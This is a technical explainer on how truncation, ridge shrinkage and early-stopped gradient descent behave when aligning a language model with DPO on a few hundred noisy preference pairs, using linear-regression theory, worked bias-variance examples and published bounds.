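# Truncated, shrunk and full updates in preference alignment with little data

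## Preference pairs, weight updates and the problem of few data

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model can write fluent text and follow instructions, and its developers adjust it to give the kind of answer people prefer. They use comparisons in which an annotator or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Large projects collect hundreds of thousands of these comparisons, while a small team with an unusual criterion may have 300.

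When a model has billions of adjustable weights and only 300 comparisons to learn from, the result depends heavily on how training uses the data. Developers can keep only a few directions of the change to the weights and drop the rest. They can shrink the whole change, most strongly where the evidence is weakest. Or they can train every weight until the model fits the comparisons. Statisticians have long studied the same choice in linear regression, and their results are a natural starting point, although a language model is not a linear regression.

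### A preference pair

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The preferred response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows this rule throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and does not follow the rule, because Lambert generated it with the same model but left the rule out of the request.

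Lambert adds that the second poem is also weaker. The two responses therefore differ in their first letters, in quality and no doubt in many other ways, but the label records only which one was preferred. This pair alone doesn't distinguish a preference for following the rule about g from a preference for better poems.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, has this loss for a pair with prompt $x$, preferred response $y^+$ and other response $y^-$:

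$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before alignment. Each fraction therefore measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the bracket compares the two responses. The whole quantity $m$ is the margin, which the logistic function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts into the implied probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$.

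Suppose the model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, so it initially favors the rejected response. The margin is 0 because training has not yet changed either value, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then moves the two values to −55 and −60. The gap has shifted by 15, so the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Values of −65 and −70 would give the same margin and loss, even though both responses would be less likely than before training. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice, the rejected one by more.

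The factor $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given loss. A margin of 3 (an implied probability of 95%) requires the log-probability gap to shift by 30 at $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and by 6 at $\beta=0.5$, which they used for summarization.

The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference model. The best model under that objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under this model to its reference probability, plus a term from the rescaling. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the difference is $m$. Under the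 standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability of preferring one response to the other is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, which here is $\sigma(m)$.

Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start, 0.18 at a margin of 1.5 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Pairs therefore lose influence as the model learns to rank them well, and those it ranks badly dominate the training.

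### The update

The update is the weights after alignment minus the weights before it. One can write it as a single vector $\Delta\theta$, which has seven billion entries for a model with seven billion weights, or as a set of matrices $\Delta W$ for each layer, matching how the network stores its weights. One 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries.

The long vector makes it easier to study how the update changes the margins. Regression is a reasonable first model because, for a small update, each margin changes almost linearly with the weights, so $m_i \approx \langle \phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$. Here $\phi_i$, the gradient feature of pair $i$, is the gradient of that pair's margin with respect to the weights, taken at the starting model. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) base their analysis on this approximation and warn that it is not guaranteed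 to hold throughout the training of a large model.

### Singular value decomposition

"Directions" of a matrix have a precise meaning, which comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is a column of length one times a row of length one, multiplied by a positive number, the singular value. The columns are at right angles to each other, and so are the rows. A small case:

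$$\begin{pmatrix}2.1&1.9\\1.9&2.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\-0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece has singular value 4 and direction (1, 1), up to scale. The second has singular value 0.2 and direction (1, −1). So the matrix stretches vectors along (1, 1) fourfold and shrinks vectors along (1, −1) to a fifth of their length. The number of pieces is the rank, here 2. Dropping the smallest pieces gives the closest matrix of lower rank, and here the first piece accounts for 99.75% of the sum of squared entries.

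The SVD can be applied to two different matrices. One is the update $\Delta W$ of a single weight matrix, where the SVD shows how many directions the update uses. The other is the table with one gradient feature per row, 300 rows by seven billion columns, where the SVD shows which combinations of weights the pairs test strongly and which they hardly test at all. Truncating one is not equivalent to truncating the other. The regression theory is about the table, while most of the engineering is about $\Delta W$.

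### LoRA and full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper scheme, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains a product of two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$, so its rank cannot exceed $r$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the update is zero at first. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when $r$ changes. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first $r$ they tried.

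LoRA was designed largely to save memory and storage. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using it at rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This reduction does not solve the problem of small samples. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives width 4096 and rank 8 as an example. At those sizes, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers per square matrix, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning trains. With 300 preference pairs, that is still more than 200 numbers per pair in just one of the model's many matrices.

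### What 300 noisy pairs can settle

Some of the 300 labels will be wrong, and estimates of how many vary. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a usual range of 20% to 40%, or 60 to 120 pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, or 15 to 60 pairs. Agreement between annotators suggests that error rates in both ranges occur. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and gives a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. If two annotators err independently and equally often, 80% agreement implies that each mislabels about 11% of pairs, and 60% to 75% agreement implies roughly 15% to 28%.

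Some of this apparent error is disagreement between groups of annotators. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. More careful annotators would not remove this disagreement, and hiring from a different group would only change whose preferences the labels record.

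The small matrix above can illustrate how noise affects an update if each row is the gradient feature of one pair in a model with two weights. Suppose the best update is (0.5, 0.5), which gives both pairs a margin of 2, and noise shifts the target margins to 2.2 and 1.8. Real pairs have a winner but no target margin, so this example borrows targets from ordinary regression. The only update that fits both noisy targets exactly is (1.5, −0.5). A 10% error in the data has tripled one weight and flipped the sign of the other. This happens because fitting the data along the direction with singular value 0.2 means dividing by 0.2, which multiplies the noise by five. The two updates give similar margins on the training pairs, but on a new pair with gradient feature (1, −1), the best update gives a margin of 0 and the noisy one gives a margin of 2.

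With 300 pairs and seven billion weights, the table of gradient features has at most 300 nonzero singular values. In the linear approximation, the weights can therefore move in billions of directions without changing any training margin, so any number of updates fit the pairs equally well. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in these directions, because each of its steps is a weighted sum of gradient features. Directions for which the pairs provide only weak evidence are harder to handle. If only three pairs bear on how to write verse, one wrong label is a third of the evidence, whereas a few dozen wrong labels mostly average out if all 300 pairs bear on whether answers should be shorter.

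Bias and variance are the standard terms for the trade-off. If we collected 300 fresh pairs many times and trained on each set, the variance would be the scatter of the resulting updates around their average, and the bias would be the gap between that average and the best update. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Leaving the model unchanged has no variance, but its bias is the entire best update. Fitting every pair exactly has little bias in the directions the pairs test, but its variance can be very large in the directions they test only weakly.

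### Truncation, shrinkage and full gradient training

Truncation keeps some directions whole and drops the rest. The textbook form is principal component regression (PCR), which is least squares on only the highest-variance directions of the inputs. In the toy example, it keeps (1, 1), drops (1, −1) and returns (0.5, 0.5). This is the right answer only because the example places the best update along (1, 1). If the best update had been (1.5, −0.5), truncation would have dropped the larger part of it. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (2024), Uppaal, He and colleagues apply truncation to language models. They take the differences between a model's internal representations of toxic and non-toxic texts, keep the top two to ten singular directions of those differences, and project these directions out of the weights. LoRA with a small rank is loosely related, since it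 limits the number of directions in each matrix's update, but training determines which ones.

Shrinkage damps directions gradually, the low-variance ones most. Ridge regression does this by penalizing the squared size of the coefficients. Early stopping does something similar by halting gradient descent before it has fitted the weak directions, which it learns last. If shrinkage keeps 98% of the strong part of the toy solution and 10% of the weak part, the update is (0.59, 0.39). This is slightly wrong if the true solution is (0.5, 0.5), but it keeps a little of the weak direction in case the true solution includes it. Shrinkage doesn't need a cutoff, but someone still has to choose the penalty or the stopping time.

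Full gradient training updates all weights by gradient descent until the training loss is low, with no rank limit and no early stop. (Full fine-tuning also lets every weight move, but it can be stopped early.) In the toy example, full gradient training ends at (1.5, −0.5). It discards no evidence, which helps when the labels are clean and the weak directions matter. DPO's weighting makes wrong labels more harmful because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the pairs that a model ranks worst get the most weight, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. It is also not obvious how long training must run to reach a low loss. The default settings of Rafailov and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps, at 64 pairs a step. With 300 pairs, that warm-up alone takes 32 passes through the data.

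## How truncation, ridge and gradient descent treat each direction

In linear regression, truncation, ridge and gradient descent start from the same least-squares fit and the same directions. They differ only in how much of the fit they keep along each direction, so one error formula covers all three.

### Regression along the eigenvectors

Take $n$ training inputs as the rows of a table $X$, with targets

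$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ is the true coefficient vector and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across rows with variance $\sigma^2$. In the linear approximation to preference training, each row is the gradient feature of one pair, $y$ holds the target margins and $w$ is the best update. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero therefore means shrinking towards the starting model.

The input covariance is $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are the singular directions of $X$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the corresponding squared singular value divided by $n$, which equals the average squared size of the inputs along $u_i$. In the two-pair example, the singular values 4 and 0.2 give eigenvalues of 8 and 0.02.

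Write $w_i$ for the coordinate of $w$ along $u_i$. In these coordinates the regression falls apart into separate one-dimensional problems. The vectors $v_i = Xu_i/\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and projecting the targets onto them gives

$$v_i^\top y = \sqrt{n\lambda_i}\,w_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. That is one noisy measurement per direction. Least squares divides it by $\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$ to estimate $w_i$, which divides the noise by the same number, so the estimate has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$. With 300 samples and $\sigma^2=1$, this is 1/300 for a direction with eigenvalue 1 and 1/3 for a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

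### The filters

A spectral filter $g$ multiplies the least-squares estimate along $u_i$ by $g(\lambda_i)$. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, require only that $g(0)=0$, which means that directions the inputs never test get a coefficient of zero. They call a filter monotone if it never keeps less of a stronger direction than of a weaker one. The main examples are these:

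| Method | Fraction kept, $g(z)$ | Setting to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 for $z>0$ | none |
| PCR (truncation) | 1 if $z>\rho$, else 0 | threshold $\rho$ |
| Ridge regression | $z/(z+\lambda)$ | penalty $\lambda$ |
| Gradient descent | $1-(1-\eta z)^t$ | learning rate $\eta$, steps $t$ |
| Gradient flow | $1-e^{-\tau z}$ | time $\tau$ |

Here $\lambda$ without a subscript is the ridge penalty, and $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue.

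Ridge minimizes $\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$. Along $u_i$, the solution divides by $\lambda_i+\lambda$ where least squares divides by $\lambda_i$, so ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by the filter $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$. It keeps half of the coefficient when $\lambda_i=\lambda$, nearly all of it when $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and almost none when $\lambda_i$ is much smaller. The textbook *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) describes ridge as "a smoothed truncated SVD", in which $\lambda$ sets where the transition happens.

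Gradient descent on the squared error starts from zero and repeats

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw-y)$$

Along $u_i$, each step multiplies the remaining gap to the least-squares value by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ of the gap is left, and the filter is one minus that. At a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with eigenvalue 1 is more than half fitted after 7 steps, while a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 needs 693. (The formula assumes $\eta\lambda_i\le 1$. With a larger learning rate the steps overshoot.)

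Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, with the total time $\tau=\eta t$ held fixed. It behaves much like gradient descent but has simpler formulas.

Kim and colleagues point out that two widely used optimizers, online stochastic gradient descent and Adam, are not spectral filters. The formulas here describe plain gradient descent on all the data at once.

### Bias and variance

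Along $u_i$, the filtered estimate misses the true coordinate by

$$-(1-g(\lambda_i))\,w_i + g(\lambda_i)\frac{e_i}{\sqrt{n\lambda_i}}$$

The first part is signal that the filter removed, and it is the same for every draw of the noise. The second is noise that the filter let through, and it averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when one squares the sum and takes the average. An error in coordinate $i$ changes the predictions on the training inputs by an average squared amount of $\lambda_i$ times the squared error. Adding up the directions gives the excess error:

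$$\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2\,(1-g(\lambda_i))^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i g(\lambda_i)^2$$

The first sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011) derive this decomposition for ridge and truncation in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, and Kim and colleagues derive it for monotone filters in general.

The eigenvalue has cancelled out of the variance, so every direction that a method keeps whole adds $\sigma^2/n$ of variance, however weak the direction is. The benefit of keeping direction $i$ does vary by direction. It is $\lambda_iw_i^2$, the part of the variation in the targets that the direction explains. Keeping a direction whole is therefore better than dropping it when $\lambda_iw_i^2>\sigma^2/n$.

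If partial keeping is allowed, setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction for a single direction:

$$g_i=\frac{\lambda_iw_i^2}{\lambda_iw_i^2+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2/(nw_i^2)}$$

This is the ridge filter with a penalty of $\sigma^2/(nw_i^2)$, so one ridge penalty is right for every direction only if the true coefficients all have the same size. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, assume that this holds on average. If $d$ coefficients share a total expected squared size of $\psi$, their best penalty is $\sigma^2d/(\psi n)$, the same expression with $w_i^2$ replaced by $\psi/d$. This would be a strange assumption for preference data, because it implies that the best update is as large along directions the pairs barely test as along the ones they test most.

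The formula is for a fixed design, meaning it scores predictions on the training inputs against their noise-free targets. Two things change on new inputs.

First, noise in weak directions can cause large errors again. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) also gives the error in the coefficients themselves, where the variance along $u_i$ is $\sigma^2g(\lambda_i)^2/(n\lambda_i)$ and a small eigenvalue does inflate it. This noise affects the prediction for a new pair that relies heavily on a weak direction, as it did for the pair with gradient feature (1, −1) in the two-pair example.

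Second, the sample eigenvectors only approximate the population eigenvectors. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (Cheng, 2026) uses formulas for new inputs that contain both the sample and population covariance matrices, and the error no longer splits cleanly into one term per direction.

### Why stopping early resembles a ridge penalty

For a very weak direction, gradient descent keeps about $\eta t z$ of the fit, since each of the $t$ steps closes a fraction $\eta z$ of an almost unchanged gap. Ridge keeps about $z/\lambda$. The two agree if

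$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta t}$$

For a very strong direction both filters are close to 1, so they agree there too. Doubling the number of steps therefore has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty. This match is standard. For example, *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) labels gradient flow by $\lambda$ and runs it for a time of $1/\lambda$.

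In between, the filters differ:

| Eigenvalue as a multiple of $\lambda$ | Ridge keeps | Gradient flow keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.995% |

Under this match, gradient flow always keeps at least as much of each direction as ridge does. Ali and colleagues find that it never keeps more than 1.2985 times as much. The ratio is largest at an eigenvalue of about 1.8 times $\lambda$, where flow keeps 83% and ridge 64%. They also note that no rule for converting time into penalty makes the two filters equal.

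A ratio of at most 1.3 makes ridge and flow nearly equivalent in variance. Their bias depends on the fraction left unfitted, and the ratio between those fractions grows without limit as $x$ increases. Ridge leaves $1/(1+x)$ of a direction whose eigenvalue is $x$ times $\lambda$, and flow leaves $e^{-x}$. In the last row of the table, ridge leaves 9.1% and flow 0.005%, a ratio of about 2,000. *Sharp convergence rates for Spectral methods via the feature space decomposition method* (2025) traces the differences in risk between spectral methods to this unfitted fraction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, find the same contrast with randomly drawn inputs. The bias of ridge in strong directions falls only polynomially as the regularization weakens, while that of early-stopped gradient descent can fall exponentially, down to a floor set by the bias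 of least squares.

Ali and colleagues show that ridge regression can reproduce the early-stopped solution exactly only if each direction has its own penalty. For gradient flow, that penalty is $\lambda_i/(e^{\tau\lambda_i}-1)$. At $\tau=3$ it is 0.33 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, almost exactly $1/\tau$, but only 0.052 for an eigenvalue of 1. Early stopping thus acts like a ridge regression that penalizes strong directions less.

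*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves the equivalence for essentially any learning-rate schedule. The leftover fraction is then the product of $1-\eta_k\lambda_i$ over the steps $k$. When the steps are small, this is close to $e^{-\tau\lambda_i}$, where $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates, so that sum matters rather than the number of steps. For example, a linear warm-up over 150 steps has about the same effect as 75 steps at the full rate. If the learning rate decays so fast that its sum stays finite, the weak directions remain partly unfitted however long training runs, and the schedule has the same effect as stopping early.

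Iterated ridge is a family of methods between ridge and gradient flow. It solves the ridge problem repeatedly, each time penalizing the distance from the previous solution instead of from zero. After $p$ rounds, it leaves a fraction $(\lambda/(z+\lambda))^p$ unfitted. One round is ordinary ridge, and the method approaches gradient flow as the number of rounds grows and the penalty increases in proportion.

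### Three strong directions among 300

In this example, $n=300$ and $\sigma^2=1$. Three directions have eigenvalue 1, and each has a signal $\lambda_iw_i^2$ of 0.1. The other 297 have eigenvalue 0.01 and no signal. The total signal is 0.3 and the noise variance is 1, so most of the variation in the targets is noise. This corresponds to a preference dataset whose pairs differ strongly in three ways that affect the preference, along with hundreds of slight differences that have no effect on it.

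With $g_s$ for the fraction kept of the strong directions and $g_w$ for the weak ones, the error is

$$0.3\,(1-g_s)^2+0.01\,g_s^2+0.99\,g_w^2$$

since 3/300 is 0.01 and 297/300 is 0.99.

| Treatment | $g_s$ | $g_w$ | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Full least-squares fit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truncation to three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
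| Best ridge ($\lambda\approx0.15$) | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.0051 | 0.0114 | 0.0165 |
| Best-stopped flow ($\tau\approx3$) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.0099 | 0.0106 |

The full fit has more than three times the error of no training. With 300 independent inputs and 300 coefficients, it reproduces the noisy targets exactly, so its error is the noise. Directions with nothing to learn account for 0.99 of the total error of 1.00.

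Truncation is best here because all the signal in this example lies in the directions it keeps. Ridge applies one penalty to all directions. At $\lambda=0.15$ it removes 13% of the update along the strong directions and keeps 6% along the weak ones. A larger penalty would lose more signal, and a smaller one would admit more noise. Flow faces the same trade-off but does better than ridge, because it has nearly finished fitting the strong directions before the weak ones have moved much. Two rounds of iterated ridge, with the penalty tuned, fall between ridge and flow at 0.0127. Dhillon and colleagues construct more extreme examples of this kind, in which even the best ridge penalty does arbitrarily worse than truncation.

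The match $\lambda=1/\tau$ does not convert the best setting for flow into the best setting for ridge. Flow does best at $\tau=3$, which corresponds to a ridge penalty of 0.33. Ridge has an error of 0.025 at that penalty because it discards a quarter of each strong direction. Someone who switches methods should tune again rather than convert the old setting.

Stopping late raises the error more than stopping a little early. The error of flow is 0.013 at $\tau=2$ and 0.077 at $\tau=30$, which is ten times the best stopping time. Beyond about $\tau=78$, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. Flow eventually reaches the full fit's error of 1.0, delayed only by the small eigenvalue of the weak directions.

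That delay depends on the size of the gap between eigenvalues. Suppose the weak directions have eigenvalue 0.1 instead of 0.01, with the signals unchanged. Truncation still has an error of 0.010, because the fixed-design formula charges it nothing for a narrower gap. The best flow rises to about 0.040 and the best ridge to about 0.065. So when the signal really is confined to the top directions, truncation has its largest advantage over early stopping where the spectrum has a modest step and not a cliff. (In practice a modest step also makes it harder to estimate from the sample which directions are the top ones.)

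### When a weak direction carries signal

Now move some of the signal. The three strong directions carry 0.2 in total, and one of the 297 weak directions carries 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 as before, and the total signal is still 0.3. The error becomes

$$0.2\,(1-g_s)^2+0.01\,g_s^2+0.1\,(1-g_w)^2+0.99\,g_w^2$$

| Treatment | $g_s$ | $g_w$ | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
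| Truncation to three | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Best ridge ($\lambda\approx0.09$) | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| Best-stopped flow ($\tau\approx9.5$) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.101 |

Truncation loses the weak signal entirely, and that loss makes up ten elevenths of its error. Ridge and flow recover some of the signal and have lower error, but only by about 8%. The gain is small because a filter depends only on the eigenvalue, which is the same for all 297 weak directions. To keep a tenth of the useful direction, ridge and flow must also keep a tenth of the noise in the other 296.

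This limit is quite general. Suppose a group of directions with equal eigenvalues carries a total signal $S$, and keeping the whole group adds variance $V$. The error from the group is $S$ if it is dropped, $V$ if it is kept, and $SV/(S+V)$ under the best partial filter, which is at least half the smaller of $S$ and $V$. Damping helps most when signal and noise are equal, where it halves the error. In the example $S$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 0.99, so the lowest possible error for the weak group is 0.091, against 0.1 for dropping it. The theorems that place truncation within a constant factor of other filters use similar arithmetic.

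Damping looks more useful when nobody knows which of the two cases holds. If training stops at $\tau=3$ in both, the error is 0.0006 higher than with truncation in the first case. In the second, it is 0.105, about 0.005 lower than with truncation. Ridge with the penalty fixed at 0.15 is less attractive, since its error is 0.0065 higher than truncation's in the first case and 0.007 lower in the second.

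Knowing which weak direction is useful would reduce the error by much more than any of these differences. Least squares on that direction and the three strong ones would have an error of 4/300, or 0.013, about an eighth of the error of ridge and flow. No choice of threshold, penalty or stopping time achieves this, because the inputs alone do not distinguish the useful weak direction from the other 296. Identifying it requires information from the labels or from outside the dataset.

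## What is proved about which filter predicts best

In the two examples with 300 samples, truncation had 39% less error than the best ridge penalty when the strong directions held all the signal, and 9% more when one weak direction held a third of it. More generally, several theorems limit how much worse truncation can do than a filter that damps gradually, while on some problems its advantage can be arbitrarily large. But these theorems compare methods only up to a constant factor, which matters a great deal with 300 pairs.

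### Truncation against ridge on the training inputs

Dhillon and colleagues compare ridge at penalty $\lambda$ with truncation that keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is at least $\lambda$. In a fixed design, the error of truncation is at most four times that of ridge for every penalty, signal and set of inputs.

Both errors are sums over directions, so it is enough to compare them one direction at a time. If $\lambda_i\ge\lambda$, truncation keeps the direction whole and its error there is $\sigma^2/n$. Ridge keeps at least half of the direction, so its variance alone is at least a quarter of that:

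$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2\ \ge\ \frac14\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $\lambda_i<\lambda$, truncation drops the direction and its error there is the whole signal, $\lambda_iw_i^2$. Ridge leaves more than half of the coefficient unfitted, so its squared bias alone is at least a quarter of the signal:

$$\lambda_iw_i^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2\ \ge\ \frac14\,\lambda_iw_i^2$$

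No term in truncation's error exceeds four times the matching term for ridge, so the sum doesn't either.

This proof understates ridge's risk because it ignores ridge's bias in the strong directions and its variance in the weak ones. A ratio near 4 also requires eigenvalues close to the penalty. At an eigenvalue ten times the penalty, the bound for that direction is 1.21.

The same argument covers any monotone filter that keeps between 0% and 100% of each direction. Such a filter can be rounded by fully keeping each direction it keeps at least half of and dropping the rest. Because the filter is monotone, the directions kept are the strongest ones, so the result is a truncation. Its error is at most four times the original filter's.

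A better rounding point lowers the constant to 2. Suppose the point is random and falls below $g$ with probability $2g^2$ for $g\le\frac12$ and $1-2(1-g)^2$ for larger $g$. If the filter keeps a fraction $g$ of some direction, the rounded version keeps all of it with probability at most $2g^2$ and drops it with probability at most $2(1-g)^2$. The filter's error weights variance by $g^2$ and signal by $(1-g)^2$, so the average error after rounding is at most twice the filter's. At least one fixed rounding point does as well as this average.

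The constant cannot be below 2, because damping can halve the error when all directions have the same eigenvalue. This follows from the earlier formula $SV/(S+V)$ with $S=V$.

In the other direction, no constant bounds how many times larger ridge's error can be than truncation's. Dhillon and colleagues construct problems in which one strong direction holds all the signal and many weaker ones hold none. In one example, the strong direction has eigenvalue 10 and 1,000 weak ones have eigenvalue 1. In units of the variance that one fully kept direction adds, the signal is 1,210. Truncation then has an error of 1, compared with about 127 for ridge with the best penalty and about 55 for gradient flow stopped at the best time. The ratio of ridge's error to truncation's grows without limit as the strong eigenvalue and the number of weak directions increase together.

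Dhillon and colleagues also tried both methods on two real datasets with 117 and 241 features. They fitted samples with as few as one-fifth as many examples as features, and treated a least-squares fit to all the data as the truth. The ratio of the two methods' errors stayed below 4 and was often below 1. But they set the threshold and the penalty to the same number in each comparison, so we can't tell from these results which method has the lower error when each uses its own best setting.

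### Early stopping against ridge

Gradient flow stopped at time $1/\lambda$ keeps between 1 and 1.2985 times as much of each direction as ridge, so its bias is no larger and its variance is at most $1.2985^2=1.69$ times as large. Its error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time. Ali and colleagues prove this for the error in the coefficients and for predictions on the training inputs, whatever the signal. For new inputs, they prove it only on average over signals with no preferred direction (an isotropic prior), and they leave open whether it holds for each signal.

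Under the same prior, with each method at its best setting, the error of flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. Flow can't have a lower error than ridge here because the prior is isotropic, which makes the same penalty right for every direction. In a simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 features, flow stopped at the best time had 0.4% more error in the coefficients than ridge with the best penalty.

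Wu and colleagues show, without assuming a prior, that early stopping is never much worse than ridge in correctly specified linear regression. If gradient descent stops at a time inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, its error on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge. On some problems, even with the best penalty, ridge has a larger error than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of $n$, because it leaves bias in strong directions.

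They also collect older worst-case results for problems whose eigenvalues decay as a power law. Early-stopped gradient descent attains the best possible rate on all of these problems. Ridge attains it only if the signal is not too concentrated in the strong directions, even though a concentrated signal should be easier to learn.

Full gradient descent and online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once, each beat the other by a power of $n$ on some problems. When the eigenvalues decay quickly and without sudden drops, full gradient descent is worse by at most a constant factor.

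### Truncation against every monotone filter

The rounding argument does not apply directly to new inputs, because the error on them does not split into one term per direction. Kim and colleagues prove that its conclusion still holds. For any monotone filter that keeps between 0% and 100% of each direction, truncation at some threshold has at most a constant times that filter's error. This holds with probability at least 99% over the draw of the inputs, once $n$ is large enough.

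The proof uses the bound on the signal-to-noise ratio when the competing filter lets through so much noise that its error is comparable to $\sigma^2$. Truncation can then keep nothing, which makes its error the whole signal. If the signal is at most $b$ times the noise variance, this error is at most $b\sigma^2$, which is within a constant factor of the competitor's. Without a bound on $b$, the error from keeping nothing could be arbitrarily large.

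Kim and colleagues also prove that for every sufficiently large $n$ there is a problem on which the best truncation beats the best ridge, gradient descent and gradient flow by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. The same result holds against any filter that rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, including iterated ridge and one that rises linearly up to a threshold and stays at 1 beyond it.

Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because early stopping always leaves a little of the strong directions unfitted. But that remainder shrinks exponentially with training time, so it can explain only a logarithmic gap. The larger gap comes from variance, because a gradual filter keeps a little of each weak direction, whereas a step filter removes them all. These small contributions add up when there are many weak directions. If gradient descent keeps 20% of each of 297 weak directions, together they contribute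 $0.2^2\times297\approx12$ times the variance of one fully kept direction.

Applying their bounds to a simple case shows where $\sqrt n$ comes from. One strong direction has eigenvalue 1 and a signal of $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$. There are also several times $n$ weak directions, each with eigenvalue $n^{-1/4}$ and no signal. If gradient descent stops early, it misses much of the signal and has an error of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$. If it runs long enough to fit the strong direction, noise from the weak ones adds about as much error. Truncation to one component fits the strong direction and leaves out the weak ones, so its error is of order $\sigma^2/n$.

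| Comparison | Predictions on | Signal | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation with ridge (Dhillon and colleagues) | Training inputs | Any | 4 times |
| Gradient flow with ridge (Ali and colleagues) | Training inputs | Any | 1.69 times |
| Gradient flow with ridge (Ali and colleagues) | New inputs | Averaged over an isotropic prior | 1.69 times |
| Gradient descent with ridge (Wu and colleagues) | New inputs | Any | Unspecified constant |
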